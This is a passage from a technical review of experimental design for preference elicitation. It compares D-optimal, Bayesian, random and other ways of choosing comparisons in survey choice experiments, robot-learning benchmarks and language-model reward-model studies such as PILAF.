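In the gambling problem, the researchers also reduced the harm by assuming that choices were ten times less sensitive to value than they really were. The fitted model could not compensate for the lower sensitivity because α had to lie between 0 and 1. A Bradley-Terry reward model can usually compensate by increasing its weights. If the developer divides every reward difference by ten before converting it to a probability, the fitted weights grow tenfold and the predictions do not change, so the assumption matters only if a prior or a penalty limits the size of the weights. In a further test, the researchers fitted a straight-line logistic regression to choices generated by a quadratic, and assuming more noise reduced the bias but never removed it.

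The paper also recommends testing the model for misspecification, fitting more flexible models such as Gaussian processes, and adding exploratory questions. It does not simulate a mixture of active and random questions, so it does not estimate what share should be random.

### A landscape survey with four designs

Survey economists also have to choose which comparisons to ask about when they study people's preferences between policies or products. Ferrini and Scarpa (2005), in *Experimental Designs for Environmental Valuation with Choice-Experiments*, based their simulation on a real survey about rural landscapes. Each question offered two tax-funded improvement schemes and the option of no change. The schemes could include some action or a lot of action on mountain land, stone walls, farmyards and cultural heritage. The aim was to estimate willingness to pay, which is the weight on an improvement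 divided by the weight on the tax.

They compared four designs:

- The shifted design starts from a standard orthogonal design, in which the attributes are uncorrelated. It creates competing options by moving every attribute to its next level, and needs no guess about the weights.
- The point-guess design is D-optimal for one assumed set of weights.
- The vague-prior design averages the D-criterion over a wide uniform distribution of weights.
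- The pilot-prior design averages it over the estimates from a pilot study and their uncertainty.

The table gives the mean squared error in estimated willingness to pay for a lot of action on mountain land. The true willingness to pay was 19.35. Each error is calculated from 550 simulated surveys.

| Design | Right model, 100 observations | Right model, 500 observations | Overly flexible model, 100 observations | Overly flexible model, 500 observations |
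|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 22.1 | 8.1 | 42.0 | 15.7 |
| Point guess | 22.8 | 4.3 | 60.9 | 16.9 |
| Vague prior | 29.9 | 5.6 | 47.5 | 7.9 |
| Pilot prior | 18.6 | 4.2 | 27.6 | 7.2 |

The pilot-prior design had the lowest error in every column. With 100 observations and the right model, the shifted design was almost as good, and better than the design with a vague prior.

Ferrini and Scarpa describe the last two columns as an incorrect specification. The fitted model allows for a general attitude towards leaving things as they are and for correlated noise between the two schemes, neither of which the simulated people had. But the true model is a special case of the fitted one, so the fitted model can still reproduce every choice probability. These columns therefore show how much unnecessary parameters increase the error. The increase was largest for the point-guess design, whose error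 rose by a factor of 2.7 with 100 observations and 3.9 with 500.

Ferrini and Scarpa also ran the reverse case, in which the simulated people did have these extra features and the fitted model included them, but the designer had optimised the questions for the simpler model. The shifted design was now the most accurate, and the designs that had used more information about the weights produced more bias. They conclude that researchers without good prior information may be better off with the simple design. They did not simulate a fitted model that was too simple to describe the simulated people, which is the case where the choice of questions changes the estimates even with unlimited data.

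With the right model, the shifted design overestimated willingness to pay by about 11% with 500 observations and by nearly the same amount with 100. This constant bias may be an artefact of the simulation, because maximum-likelihood estimates should approach the truth as data accumulate, whichever design produced them. The bias accounts for more than half of the shifted design's error at 500 observations. Without it, the error would have been about 3.8, the lowest in that column instead of the highest.

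The D-criterion was a poor guide to accuracy here. At the true weights, it was about 35% worse for the pilot-prior design than for the point-guess design, although the pilot-prior design had the lower error. The criterion covers all the weights together, while the table covers only the ratio of two of them.

### When the guess about the weights is wrong

In *D-efficient or deficient?*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018) kept the form of the model correct and varied only how far the designer's guess was from the truth. Simulated travellers chose between two journeys that differed in duration and price. The goal was to estimate the value of time, the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. Several designs assumed that this was $20, while the true value ranged from $0 to $100. Each design had 200 questions, each answered by two simulated people.

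In survey research, a D-efficient design is one that a search algorithm has brought close to D-optimal for a guessed set of weights.

| Design | Precision as the true value of time changes |
|---|---|
| D-efficient, guess of $20 | Best from $10 to $30, worst below $5 and above $40, deteriorates rapidly from about $50 |
| Bayesian, $20 with a standard deviation of $6 | Similar to the D-efficient design, deteriorates rapidly from about $50 |
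| Bayesian, $20 with a standard deviation of $12 | Deteriorates rapidly from about $80 |
| Random, orthogonal | Deteriorate rapidly from about $80 |
| Orthogonal, without questions that have an obvious answer | Close to the D-efficient design from $10 to $30, best above $50 |

Nearly all the designs performed similarly between $10 and $30, so the gain from a good guess was small compared with the loss from a bad one.

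The D-efficient design fails because most of its questions are useful only near the designer's guess. Suppose one journey is 36 minutes faster than another and costs $12 more. A traveller who values time at $20 an hour, which is near the guess, is indifferent between the two. At $25 an hour, 95% of people would choose the faster journey. At $50 an hour, only about one person in 66 million would choose the slower one, so the answer cannot distinguish $50 from $70. A random design also includes questions that trade time for money at much higher and lower rates.

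These figures depend on how noisy the simulated choices are. If the same travellers were ten times less sensitive to time and money, 86% of those who valued time at $50 would choose the faster journey, so the question would still be informative. The D-efficient design would then tolerate a larger error in the guess. But Walker and colleagues gave everyone the same value of time. They expect that a mixed population could make the fragile designs perform worse, because some people's values would fall outside the range the questions cover.

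The designer does not have to guess $20 and can instead assume complete indifference. A D-efficient design that did so performed much like the random and orthogonal designs, and better than them at $90 and $100. The design of Scheid and colleagues also assumes indifference, so it avoids the risk of a confident wrong guess, but it still relies on a linear reward.

Removing questions with an obvious answer gave much of the benefit of optimisation without any search. In a random design with eight possible durations and eight possible prices, about 38% of the questions offer one journey that is both faster and cheaper. Almost everyone picks it, so the answer provides little information about the value of time. The researchers had to keep questions where the journeys tied on time or price, because removing them biased the estimates. Removing the obvious questions also requires knowing that people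 prefer cheap and fast journeys. With chatbot answers, a developer may be less sure which of two answers everyone would prefer, since some readers may prefer longer answers and others shorter ones.

Another way to avoid guessing the weights is to estimate them in a small first stage and then build the design around those estimates. Walker and colleagues tried this with 1,000 answers, using either 50 or 200 of them in the first stage. The two-stage designs did better at extreme values of time, but at moderate values they did worse than a single-stage design that assumed indifference. Carrying the uncertainty of the first-stage estimates into the second design worked better than treating those estimates as exact. The researchers ran each version only ten times and warn that the result may depend on the amount of noise.

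The paper was prompted by a real survey about when people in Copenhagen leave for work. Building an efficient design for that survey was so complicated that the team left potentially important variables out of the questions. In a simulation of the survey with 16,200 answers, some standard errors rose by about 200% as the true weights increased to up to ten times the guesses. A random design did about as well as the efficient one when the weights on arriving early or late changed. When the weight on cost grew, all the efficient design's standard errors were higher.

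Efficient designs can still greatly reduce the number of answers needed when the guesses are right. Walker and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Bliemer, Rose and Hensher in which two orthogonal designs had D-errors 2.1 and 7.4 times that of an efficient design. Since the D-error is inversely proportional to the number of answers, the orthogonal designs would have needed 2.1 and 7.4 times as many answers for the same overall precision. The efficient design in that study was sensitive to a wrong guess, but averaging over a prior reduced this sensitivity.

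### Planning for interactions that may not exist

A designer who suspects a particular error in the model can plan for it. Yu, Goos and Vandebroek (2008), in *Model-robust design of conjoint choice experiments*, simulated surveys in which attributes might or might not interact. They compared three Bayesian D-optimal designs: one for main effects only, one for a model with interactions, and a composite whose criterion included both models. When the researcher did not know whether interactions were present, allowing for them in the design worked best. The composite design gave the most robust predictions.

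The earlier example of flats with four binary attributes shows why a composite can work well. Suppose people are close to indifferent, and the composite weights the logarithms of the two D-efficiencies equally. For each kind of effect, the percentages below give a design's information as a share of the most that any design could provide.

| Design | How many attributes differ between the two flats | Information about main effects | Information about two-way interactions |
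|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | Four | 100% | 0% |
| Main effects and interactions | Two in 60% of pairs, three in 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Composite | Three | 75% | 75% |

If there are no interactions, the composite needs a third more answers than the main-effects design, and the interaction design needs two thirds more. Being able to detect interactions is worth collecting a third more answers, at least with four attributes. The number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of attributes, so with many more attributes the designer has to choose which interactions to estimate.

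### Scripted teachers in control tasks

Researchers who train simulated robots from comparisons often replace the human with a scripted teacher, a program that compares two clips of movement using a true reward that the learner cannot see. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark, was an early attempt to make these teachers less perfect. It compares uniform, uncertainty-based and coverage-based selection of comparisons under teachers that are irrational in several ways. According to *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), B-Pref found that the performance of PEBBLE, a method that trains robots from such comparisons, fell by 20% when 10% of the answers were wrong.

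Xie and colleagues propose a particularly strict form of active selection, which keeps a set of reward models and discards those that conflict with the teacher's answers. It samples 16 models from the set and asks about a pair of clips only if at least five of them disagree with the rest. If a model must agree with every answer to stay in the set, one wrong answer permanently removes the true reward. The remaining models may then agree on the pairs that would reveal the mistake, so the method will not ask about those pairs.

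Their remedy is to collect answers in batches of ten and tolerate a fixed number of conflicts in each. If the designer expects up to 20% of answers to be wrong, the method keeps any reward model that agrees with at least eight of the ten. The table compares this with a baseline that uses PEBBLE's method of learning rewards. The scores measure the robot's performance under the true reward, averaged over five runs.

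| Task | Score with the true reward | Baseline, no errors | Batch cutting, no errors | Baseline, 30% errors | Batch cutting, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

Without errors, the two methods did about equally well on the first two tasks, but batch cutting lost much less performance when 30% of the answers were wrong. The test favoured batch cutting, though, because the researchers flipped a set share of the answers in each batch and gave the method that share. If each answer instead had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of batches would contain more than two errors. The true reward would then have only a 2% chance of surviving ten batches, although a similar reward might remain. In a test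 on the walking task with 20% errors, performance changed little when the method allowed for 30% errors but was much worse when it allowed for none. A cautious designer would therefore choose a tolerance above the expected error rate.

The comparison is mainly evidence about how to use unreliable answers, not which questions to ask. Xie and colleagues varied how much disagreement a pair needed before they asked about it, and found that asking about disputed pairs made learning faster. But they tested this only with perfect answers, so it is still unknown whether the advantage persists when the teacher makes mistakes.

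The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train several neural networks on the same answers and measure how much they disagree. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) question this method in *PB²*, where they found that the networks quickly became similar. When the researchers gave each robot policy its own network from such a group, the policies behaved much like those from a method that does not represent uncertainty. If all the networks share an error, they do not disagree about it, so a rule that selects comparisons by disagreement will miss it.

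They instead create variety in the behaviour itself by training several policies at once. One policy, the anchor, only maximises the learned reward. The others also receive a bonus for behaving in a way that a classifier can distinguish from the rest of the group, but only while their learned reward stays above a set fraction of the anchor's. This avoids asking the teacher about behaviour that they have already rejected. The teacher then compares clips from different policies. In an example with a goal in the top right corner of a map, the learned reward favoured the whole upper region. A single policy produced similar paths there, while the group covered a wider area, including the edges of the region.

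Driss and colleagues tested the method, which uses a group of policies, with a teacher that answered inconsistently when two clips had nearly the same true reward. Existing methods got substantially worse under this teacher, while the group of policies was considerably more robust. The result supports spreading the questions, but only over options that are still plausible. It also suggests caution about close comparisons, which single-policy methods tend to generate because all their clips come from similar behaviour.

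### What the researcher has to choose

The results of every simulation depend on the error the researcher chose to include. The gambling study shows that active selection can do lasting harm if people distort probabilities and dislike losses to a specified degree. It does not measure how far real annotators depart from a particular reward model, which a developer needs to know to decide how much precision to give up for protection against a wrong model.

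The errors in the control tasks are also fairly mild. Xie and colleagues assume that their model can represent the true reward. Flipping 30% of the answers at random still leaves the better clip with 70% of the votes on every pair. If teachers consistently preferred movements that looked smooth to ones that worked, the majority would be wrong on some pairs, and tolerating a few conflicts in each batch would not correct this. Comparing more varied clips could make the problem worse if the added clips included more movements that looked better than they were.

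Simulated respondents also answer the same way however tiring the questionnaire is. The most informative questions often ask people to choose between options they find almost equally good, and these are the hardest to answer. Ferrini and Scarpa use entropy to measure how complex the choices are. In the landscape study, the pilot-prior design had the highest entropy of the four designs, 15.9 compared with 14.0 to 14.8 for the others. They note that only field tests can fully settle whether the design keeps its statistical advantage despite the extra difficulty. If a respondent gives up on the trade-offs and always picks the lowest tax, the design's balanced questions would be almost useless for measuring the value of a landscape.

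## Experiments on language-model reward models

Experiments on language models test the designs on real prompts and answers. Researchers fix the number of labels, change only the rule for choosing comparisons, and measure the quality of the reward model or of the chatbot trained with it. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* and Liu and colleagues' work on the dual design both included early tests of this kind in 2024. Later work compared D-optimal selection with more alternatives and applied it to neural networks. Some teams began to choose comparisons to improve the final chatbot rather than to estimate the reward model's parameters precisely.

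### D-optimal selection inside a neural network

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight rules for choosing pairs.

| Rule | Pairs it selects |
|---|---|
| Random | Any pairs in the pool, with equal probability |
| D-optimal | The batch with the largest determinant of the Fisher information matrix, using the current estimates |
| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, but counting the information from earlier batches |
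| Design matrix | The batch with the largest determinant if every choice were 50:50 |
| Entropy | Pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50:50 |
| Maximum difference | Pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward |
| Coreset | A subset on which a fitted model would come close to one fitted to the whole pool |
| BatchBALD | The batch that tells a Bayesian neural network most about its own parameters |

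D-optimal design needs a reward that is linear in known features. A neural network's reward is not linear in its inputs, but it is linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer. Shen and colleagues treated those outputs as the feature vector and calculated the Fisher information for the final layer's weights only. Their network had three hidden layers of 64 units, and its input was an embedding of the prompt and the answer.

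The prompts came from the helpful and harmless halves of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each and formed 20,000 candidate pairs. They then used a rule to pick a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs, labelled the batch and retrained the whole network.

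There are far too many possible batches to search for the one with the largest determinant in a reasonable time. Shen and colleagues start from the information matrix V of all the candidate pairs and calculate how fast its determinant changes with the weight on each pair. That rate is proportional to p(1 − p)zᵀV⁻¹z, the score from the equivalence theorem, calculated for the whole pool. Taking the pairs with the highest scores is fast but, as in the dual design, can fill a batch with near-duplicates.

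Open-source reward models supplied both the labels and the ground truth for testing. The evaluation used 2,000 test prompts with 500 answers each. It measured how well the fitted model's ranking of the 500 answers matched the true ranking, and the true quality of its top-ranked answer. Choosing the best of 500 answers is a demanding test because the fitted model was trained on ten answers per prompt, so only about one training prompt in 50 would include an answer from the top 0.2%.

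The two D-optimal rules did best on both datasets and with all three language models. Their results also varied less over the five repetitions and were more stable during training than those of the other rules. The paper presents the results as learning curves and does not state how many labels D-optimal selection saved.

The pattern fits the formula for Fisher information, p(1 − p)zzᵀ. The entropy rule uses only p(1 − p), so it can select a pair of nearly identical answers. The design-matrix rule, which resembles the method of *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, uses only zzᵀ, so it can select pairs whose outcome is obvious. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) says a common approach is to select the pairs about which the reward model is least confident, but the rule that used both factors did better here.

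These results are consistent with the earlier warning about designs that compare only extremes. The network's last layer has 64 weights on features that curve in different ways as the input changes. This makes the network, like the Gaussian process model, flexible enough that D-optimal selection spreads the comparisons out instead of repeating one extreme pair. The selection is still limited by the embedding, which may barely change when a decimal point in a dose is misplaced.

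Shen and colleagues also plotted the choices in a two-dimensional example, where the true reward has two peaks. The D-optimal rule chose varied points and often compared many of them with the same point. Reusing a point this way is efficient if everyone shares one reward, because each answer places another option on the same scale. If people disagree, it could cause the problem in the earlier example with options A, B and C, where A ranked first only because every comparison included it. The two-dimensional example has a single true reward, so it cannot show whether this happens.

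The example also shows how much the results depend on the pool, since a selection rule can't pick good options that the pool doesn't contain. The peaks are at (−2.5, −2.5) and (2.5, 2.5), but the candidate points come from a standard normal distribution around zero. Only about two points in 1,000 are as far from the centre as the peaks, and most of those lie in other directions.

Smaller batches improved the D-optimal rules but made no clear difference to the others. They may help because the rule uses more recent estimates and features, and because each batch has less room for near-duplicates, but the experiment does not separate these effects. Retraining this small network on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes, so frequent updates add little computing time, though human labellers would have to work in more rounds.

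Doubling either the number of prompts in each round's pool or the number of units in each hidden layer had little effect. Shen and colleagues suggest that the method works because language-model embeddings are close to linear features of the reward. If so, the method might do worse with a poorer embedding, which they list as a limitation.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

People normally choose between two answers to the same prompt. Shen and colleagues also tested pairs of answers to different prompts, such as one about tax and one about a headache. This improved efficiency in most cases, and the two D-optimal rules remained the best.

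The entropy rule gained the most, probably because two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal rewards are often similar in other ways too, so comparing them reveals little. Answers to different prompts can have nearly equal rewards but very different features, so comparing them is informative.

Two answers to different prompts also differ more, on average, than two answers to the same prompt. If a feature varies as much between prompts as it does among the answers to one prompt, the average squared difference in that feature is twice as large for answers to different prompts. When choices are close to 50:50, each comparison across prompts therefore gives twice as much information about the weight on that feature.

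This is an advantage only if the feature has the same weight between prompts as within them. Suppose readers prefer the shorter of two answers to the same question, with a weight of −0.41 per hundred words. But long answers tend to belong to interesting questions, so the apparent weight between questions is +0.41. If length varies equally within and between questions, a model fitted to comparisons across questions would give length a weight of about zero. It would then fail to favor the shorter of two answers to the same question, even though readers prefer it and the chatbot has to rank answers to the same question.

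In discussing the assumption behind this method, Shen and colleagues argue that if a single reward covers all prompts, people can in principle compare any two prompt-answer pairs. They also argue that slightly rewording a prompt should not change which answers are good. They acknowledge, however, that the reward might change so sharply between prompts that learning it for one would help little in predicting it for another.

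The experiment could not test whether people can compare answers to different prompts, because the labels came from reward models, which score every prompt-answer pair on one scale. If the labelling model was trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, its training data did not determine how scores should compare between prompts, so the scale may be partly arbitrary. A human annotator would also have to read two prompts, and might choose the more pleasant question instead of the better answer.

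### Choosing comparisons to improve the chatbot

A developer usually wants a good chatbot, and an accurate reward model is only a means to that. Training typically tries to maximise

J = average true reward − β × KL,

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained language model and a reference model, usually the version before training on human preferences. The penalty β keeps the trained model from drifting too far.

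Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. It then fits these rewards to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model therefore also serves as the reward model, and the choice of comparisons affects it directly.

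*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the language model writes the answers that people compare. Half the time, the model writes both answers normally. The rest of the time, one answer comes from an optimistic version of the model, which favours answers with a high current reward, and the other comes from a pessimistic version, which favours answers with a low one.

The purpose is to make the comparisons improve J as directly as possible. Suppose the current reward difference between two answers is Δ. Drawing one answer from the optimistic version and one from the pessimistic version multiplies the chance of getting that pair by exp(Δ), or by exp(−Δ) if the answers come in the opposite order. In the exact form of the method, mixing these draws with normal ones multiplies the pair's frequency by a factor proportional to

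1 + (exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ))/2 = 1/(2p(1 − p)).

The method selects a pair more often when its outcome is more predictable, which exactly cancels the factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher information. For example, a pair that the current reward predicts at 88% to 12% appears 2.4 times as often as a pair predicted at 50% to 50% would. This cancellation leaves the average of zzᵀ over pairs that the language model would generate on its own.

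This average determines how precisely the comparisons measure each combination of features. Feng and colleagues prove that, at the best policy, it also determines how quickly J falls when the estimate for that combination is wrong. The method therefore gives the most precise estimates where errors would reduce J the most. D-optimality maximises the overall determinant without accounting for how much errors reduce J.

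A second advantage applies if the model is wrong. Once p(1 − p) has cancelled out, a training step on the comparisons points approximately in the direction that raises J fastest. Unlike the result about precision, this result does not require the language model to be able to represent the true reward, although the approximation gets worse as the gap between fitted and true reward differences grows. Both results assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

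The practical version simplifies the method by fixing the mixture at half and half and adjusting the model word by word rather than for the whole answer. With β = 0.1, the changes to individual words are small. If the current model chooses one word over another 88% of the time and the reference model chooses each equally often, the optimistic version chooses the first word 90% of the time and the pessimistic version 86%. These differences accumulate over a long answer.

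Feng and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts from HH-RLHF. A reward model called Skywork chose between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, in place of human annotators. In the iterative test, the language model wrote all the answers for a round before training on them. In the online test, it wrote new answers at every training step. The three alternatives were:

- Normal sampling draws both answers from the current model.
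- Best and worst of eight compares the answers with the highest and lowest current rewards among eight.
- Hybrid sampling draws one answer from the current model and one from the reference model. It also uses a different training loss, so its result does not depend only on the choice of comparisons.

| Method | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: J | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: J |
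|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

Higher reward and higher J are better, and lower KL means less drift. The online J for hybrid sampling seems to be an error, since its reward and KL imply −8.07, but −8.07 would still be the lowest in that column.

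PILAF had the highest J in both tests. In the iterative test, it reached the final reward of the other methods about halfway through, which saved around 40% of the training time and labels. Its reward was 0.36 higher than with normal sampling, which corresponds to a 59% chance of the better answer winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. In the online test, the gap was only 0.08, which corresponds to a 52% chance, and most of the improvement in J came from less drift. The table doesn't include the variation between runs, so a gap of 0.08 may not be reliable.

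PILAF needs the same number of labels as normal sampling but about 1.5 times as much computation to generate the answers. A further test started from a model that had overfitted an older dataset. With normal sampling, the model drifted quickly while its reward improved less and less. With PILAF, the drift fluctuated at first, but the final reward was higher and the final drift much smaller. This is evidence that PILAF can recover from a bad starting point, which is a different problem from a reward model of the wrong form.

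### Choosing pairs before any labels arrive

PILAF needs a partly trained model, because in the first round the current model and the reference model are identical and the method reduces to normal sampling. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) consider this first round. Since generating answers is much cheaper than labelling them, they suggest generating many answers to each prompt and paying people to compare only the most useful pairs.

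They choose the design that minimises the trace of IΣ⁻¹. The matrix I describes how much the features vary among the answers that the language model would write to the same prompt, and Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the pairs in the design. An error in a feature therefore matters more if those answers vary a lot on that feature.

Suppose the answers of the firm's chatbot vary with a standard deviation of one source in the number of sources and 300 words in length. The firm can compare answers that differ by one source or by 100 words, and its readers are nearly indifferent between the answers in each pair. A D-optimal design divides the comparisons equally between the two types. The trace criterion assigns 75% to length and 25% to sources, because errors about length would affect the chatbot's choices more. The D-optimal design would need 25% more comparisons to keep the loss in J as small.

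Han and colleagues prove that the loss in J under DPO is at most a constant times this trace divided by the number of comparisons, n, and that no method can reduce the loss below a smaller constant times the same quantity. The loss therefore falls as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in Scheid and colleagues' bound, because J is nearly flat around its maximum and small errors reduce J only slightly. These results assume that the language model can represent the true reward.

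The matrix I depends on the final language model, which doesn't exist yet, so Han and colleagues calculate it from the reference model instead. This is a reasonable approximation because training penalizes drift from the reference model, but the guarantee weakens as the difference between the two models grows. Their Σ also leaves out p(1 − p), as do designs that assume indifference.

The first test of the method used simulations in which the reward model was exactly right. The design based on the reference model did almost as well as one that used the true parameters. Choosing pairs uniformly required more labels. Sampling options from the reference model did worst and barely improved with more data.

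Drawing from the reference model did poorly, even though PILAF builds on the language model's own answers and earlier theory favoured matching the target distribution. This is probably because the simulated reference model strongly favoured a few options, so rare options appeared in very few comparisons. In one of the two simulations, each option also had its own unrelated reward. If all options are equally good, one that appears in two comparisons will win both a quarter of the time, and its estimated reward will then be far too high. A reward model that shares features between options is less vulnerable to this error, but drawing from the reference model also did badly in a simulation with shared features.

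Han and colleagues then trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one test, they selected 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two answers. In the other, they used 175 prompts, each with eight answers, and selected one of the 28 possible pairs of answers for each prompt. They ran the first test 30 times and the second 80 times. Both kinds of selection gave a better trade-off between reward and drift than taking the first 175 prompts or the first two answers. The paper shows the gain in plots but does not summarise it in a single number.

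The last test used the 160,800 comparisons in the HH-RLHF training data, where people had chosen the preferred answers. The researchers trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 50% or 60% of them. GPT-4.1 then judged its answers against the preferred answers in the test data. Models trained on the selected comparisons won more often than models trained on the first comparisons in the pool, at all three sampling temperatures.

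Two details weaken this result. The baseline takes the first comparisons in the pool, which is equivalent to random selection only if the pool is in random order. If the pool groups helpful and harmless comparisons, for example, the baseline has a different mix of topics than a random sample would. The researchers also calculated the design using a reference model already trained on the preferred answers from the entire pool, so the design could draw on information from labels that a developer in the first round would not yet have. This may matter little, but a test on newly written answers would avoid the problem.

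### Learning one person's taste

A design can also generate the options instead of selecting them from a pool. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) do this in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* for a user who wants images in a particular style. Each question shows four images, and the user picks the best.

Four programs write the prompts for the images, adding one word or phrase at each of six steps. With a vocabulary of 1,000 items, there are 10¹⁸ possible prompts, too many to score. Schacht and colleagues instead optimise how often each program uses each item at each step, which takes about 6,000 numbers per program. In this form, every local optimum is also a global optimum, and the Frank-Wolfe algorithm can solve the problem.

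Their criterion is also a trace, but the target matrix comes from the subjects of the images, such as a gate. The criterion therefore prioritizes the parts of a user's taste that affect images of those subjects. The method assumes that all four images are equally likely to win, to avoid guessing the user's preferences.

The theory covers questions that compare the latest additions to the prompts, while the experiments compared images of the whole prompt so far. Schacht and colleagues prove that questions about whole prompts give at least a quarter as much information as questions about the latest additions, if a prompt's features are the sum of its parts' features. The image-and-text embeddings in the experiments need not satisfy this condition.

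In the first experiment, the simulated users had linear preferences, so the fitted model had the correct form. The optimised questions recovered these preferences with fewer answers than random questions. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini chose images to match ten styles, such as watercolour and noir. The fitted model correctly predicted about 60% of its choices on new questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Random questions gave lower accuracy when there was less training data.

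The reward model trained on the optimised questions stayed near 60% accuracy whether it learned from 60 choices or 300. The choices it got wrong may have been inherently unpredictable, or a linear reward may have been unable to represent how GPT-4.1-mini chose. The strong penalty on large weights may also have limited accuracy. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but if the linear form was the limit, more questions of the same kind would not have helped.

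Another version trains four small language models to write prompts that maximise the determinant. Their prompts overlapped in the embedding space before training and formed four distinct clusters afterwards. A D-optimal design can therefore produce varied prompts without covering the space evenly.

### How far the experiments test a wrong model

The table shows what supplied the choices in each experiment and whether the fitted model could have reproduced them.

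| Experiment | What supplied the choices | Could the fitted model reproduce them? | Alternatives to the proposed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Reward models | Unknown | Random and five other rules |
| Feng and colleagues | A reward model, with Bradley-Terry noise | The choice rule was right, the form of the reward unknown | Normal, best and worst of eight, hybrid |
| Han and colleagues, simulations | A known reward, with Bradley-Terry noise | Yes | Uniform, weighted by the reference model |
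| Han and colleagues, HH-RLHF | People | Unknown | The first comparisons in the pool |
| Schacht and colleagues, simulated users | A known linear reward | Yes | Random |
| Schacht and colleagues, styles | GPT-4.1-mini | Unknown | Random |

None of these experiments varies the form of the true reward alone or the choice rule alone. Where the table lists "unknown", the fitted model was probably wrong to some extent, since a small network is unlikely to match a large reward model exactly. The designs still worked, but nobody measured the misfit, so the results cannot show how wrong a model has to be before D-optimal selection does worse than random selection.

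Labels from a reward model probably make the problem easier than labels from people. A reward model scores every answer with the same reward function, whereas people often disagree. It also computes its scores from a language model's representation of the text, which is similar to the embedding that the fitted model uses. Human annotators may react to a factual error that barely changes either representation. Feng and colleagues list tests with human labels as future work.

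In a small extension, the researchers could test a wrong model directly by adding a term to the labelling model's reward that the fitted model cannot represent, such as a bonus for length that reverses after 300 words. Repeating the experiment with increasingly large terms would show when each selection rule begins to fail. They could test a wrong choice rule in the same way, by making comparisons of long answers noisier or by mixing labels from two reward models that disagree.

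#### When the features change during training

Training a neural network changes its features, so a design that was optimal at the start may not be optimal later. If training only stretches the features or mixes them linearly, the D-optimal design stays the same, and so does the design that minimises the trace of IΣ⁻¹. The original design can fall short when the network learns to distinguish answers that previously had the same features, because comparing those answers would not have improved the design when it was chosen.

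The experiments handle changes in features differently. Shen and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed but recalculated the last-layer features after every batch. PILAF uses the current language model to write each new set of answers. Han and colleagues calculated the design once, with features from the reference model, and then trained the language model. Their gains suggest that the change in features did not cancel all of the design's benefit. None of the three teams compared an old design with an updated one at the same batch size, which would be needed to measure how much the change reduces that benefit.

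#### How strong random selection is

Shen and colleagues tested random selection under the conditions that suit it best, with the pool and the test prompts drawn from the same dataset. D-optimal selection still did better, which makes this the most convincing result for optimal design in this group. PILAF provides similar evidence, because its baseline, normal sampling, amounts to random selection from the current model's answers. This is a stronger baseline than a random sample of old answers because it follows the model as it changes.

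In Feng and colleagues' iterative test, choosing the predicted best and worst of eight answers gave almost the same reward as choosing two at random, and in their online test it gave a lower reward. A developer who cannot calculate the Fisher information, or does not trust the features, therefore has little reason to replace random pairs with pairs with the largest predicted differences.

#### Space-filling designs

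Shen and colleagues compared D-optimal selection with several other rules, but none was a space-filling design. Their coreset rule approximates a logistic regression on the whole pool, unlike k-centre selection, a space-filling method that some researchers also call coreset. Their design-matrix rule is not space-filling either, because it favours large difference vectors. The papers by Feng, Han, Schacht and their colleagues also have no space-filling baseline. The B-Pref benchmark included coverage-based selection, but for simulated robots and without a D-optimal alternative.

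We cannot infer how k-centre selection compares with random selection from the results comparing D-optimal selection with random pairs, because k-centre selection includes more of the rare answers. It could do better than random selection if those answers reveal a nonlinearity in the reward, or worse if they are mostly garbled text.

When applied to pairs, k-centre selection can also choose uninformative questions early. Suppose the only feature is the length of an answer, from 0 to 1, and the first question compares 0 with 1. The next three pairs it adds are 0 with 0, 1 with 1, and 0.5 with 0.5, which give no information about length. After those, it adds 0 with 0.5 and 0.5 with 1, which would reveal a peak in reward at middling lengths. A fair test against D-optimal selection would have to exclude pairs of nearly identical answers first, or choose individual answers that are spread out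 and then pair those that are far enough apart.

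## Studies with human respondents

Unlike simulated respondents, real people may change their choice rule from one question to the next. Because people's true reward is usually unknown, researchers tend to judge a design by fitting a model to the answers and checking how well it predicts other answers.

### Four designs in the field

*Comparing Designs for Choice Experiments* (Burgess, Wasi and Street, 2011) compared four designs that represent the usual methods when researchers have no prior estimates of the weights. For each design, 320 people answered 16 questions each, giving 5,120 answers.

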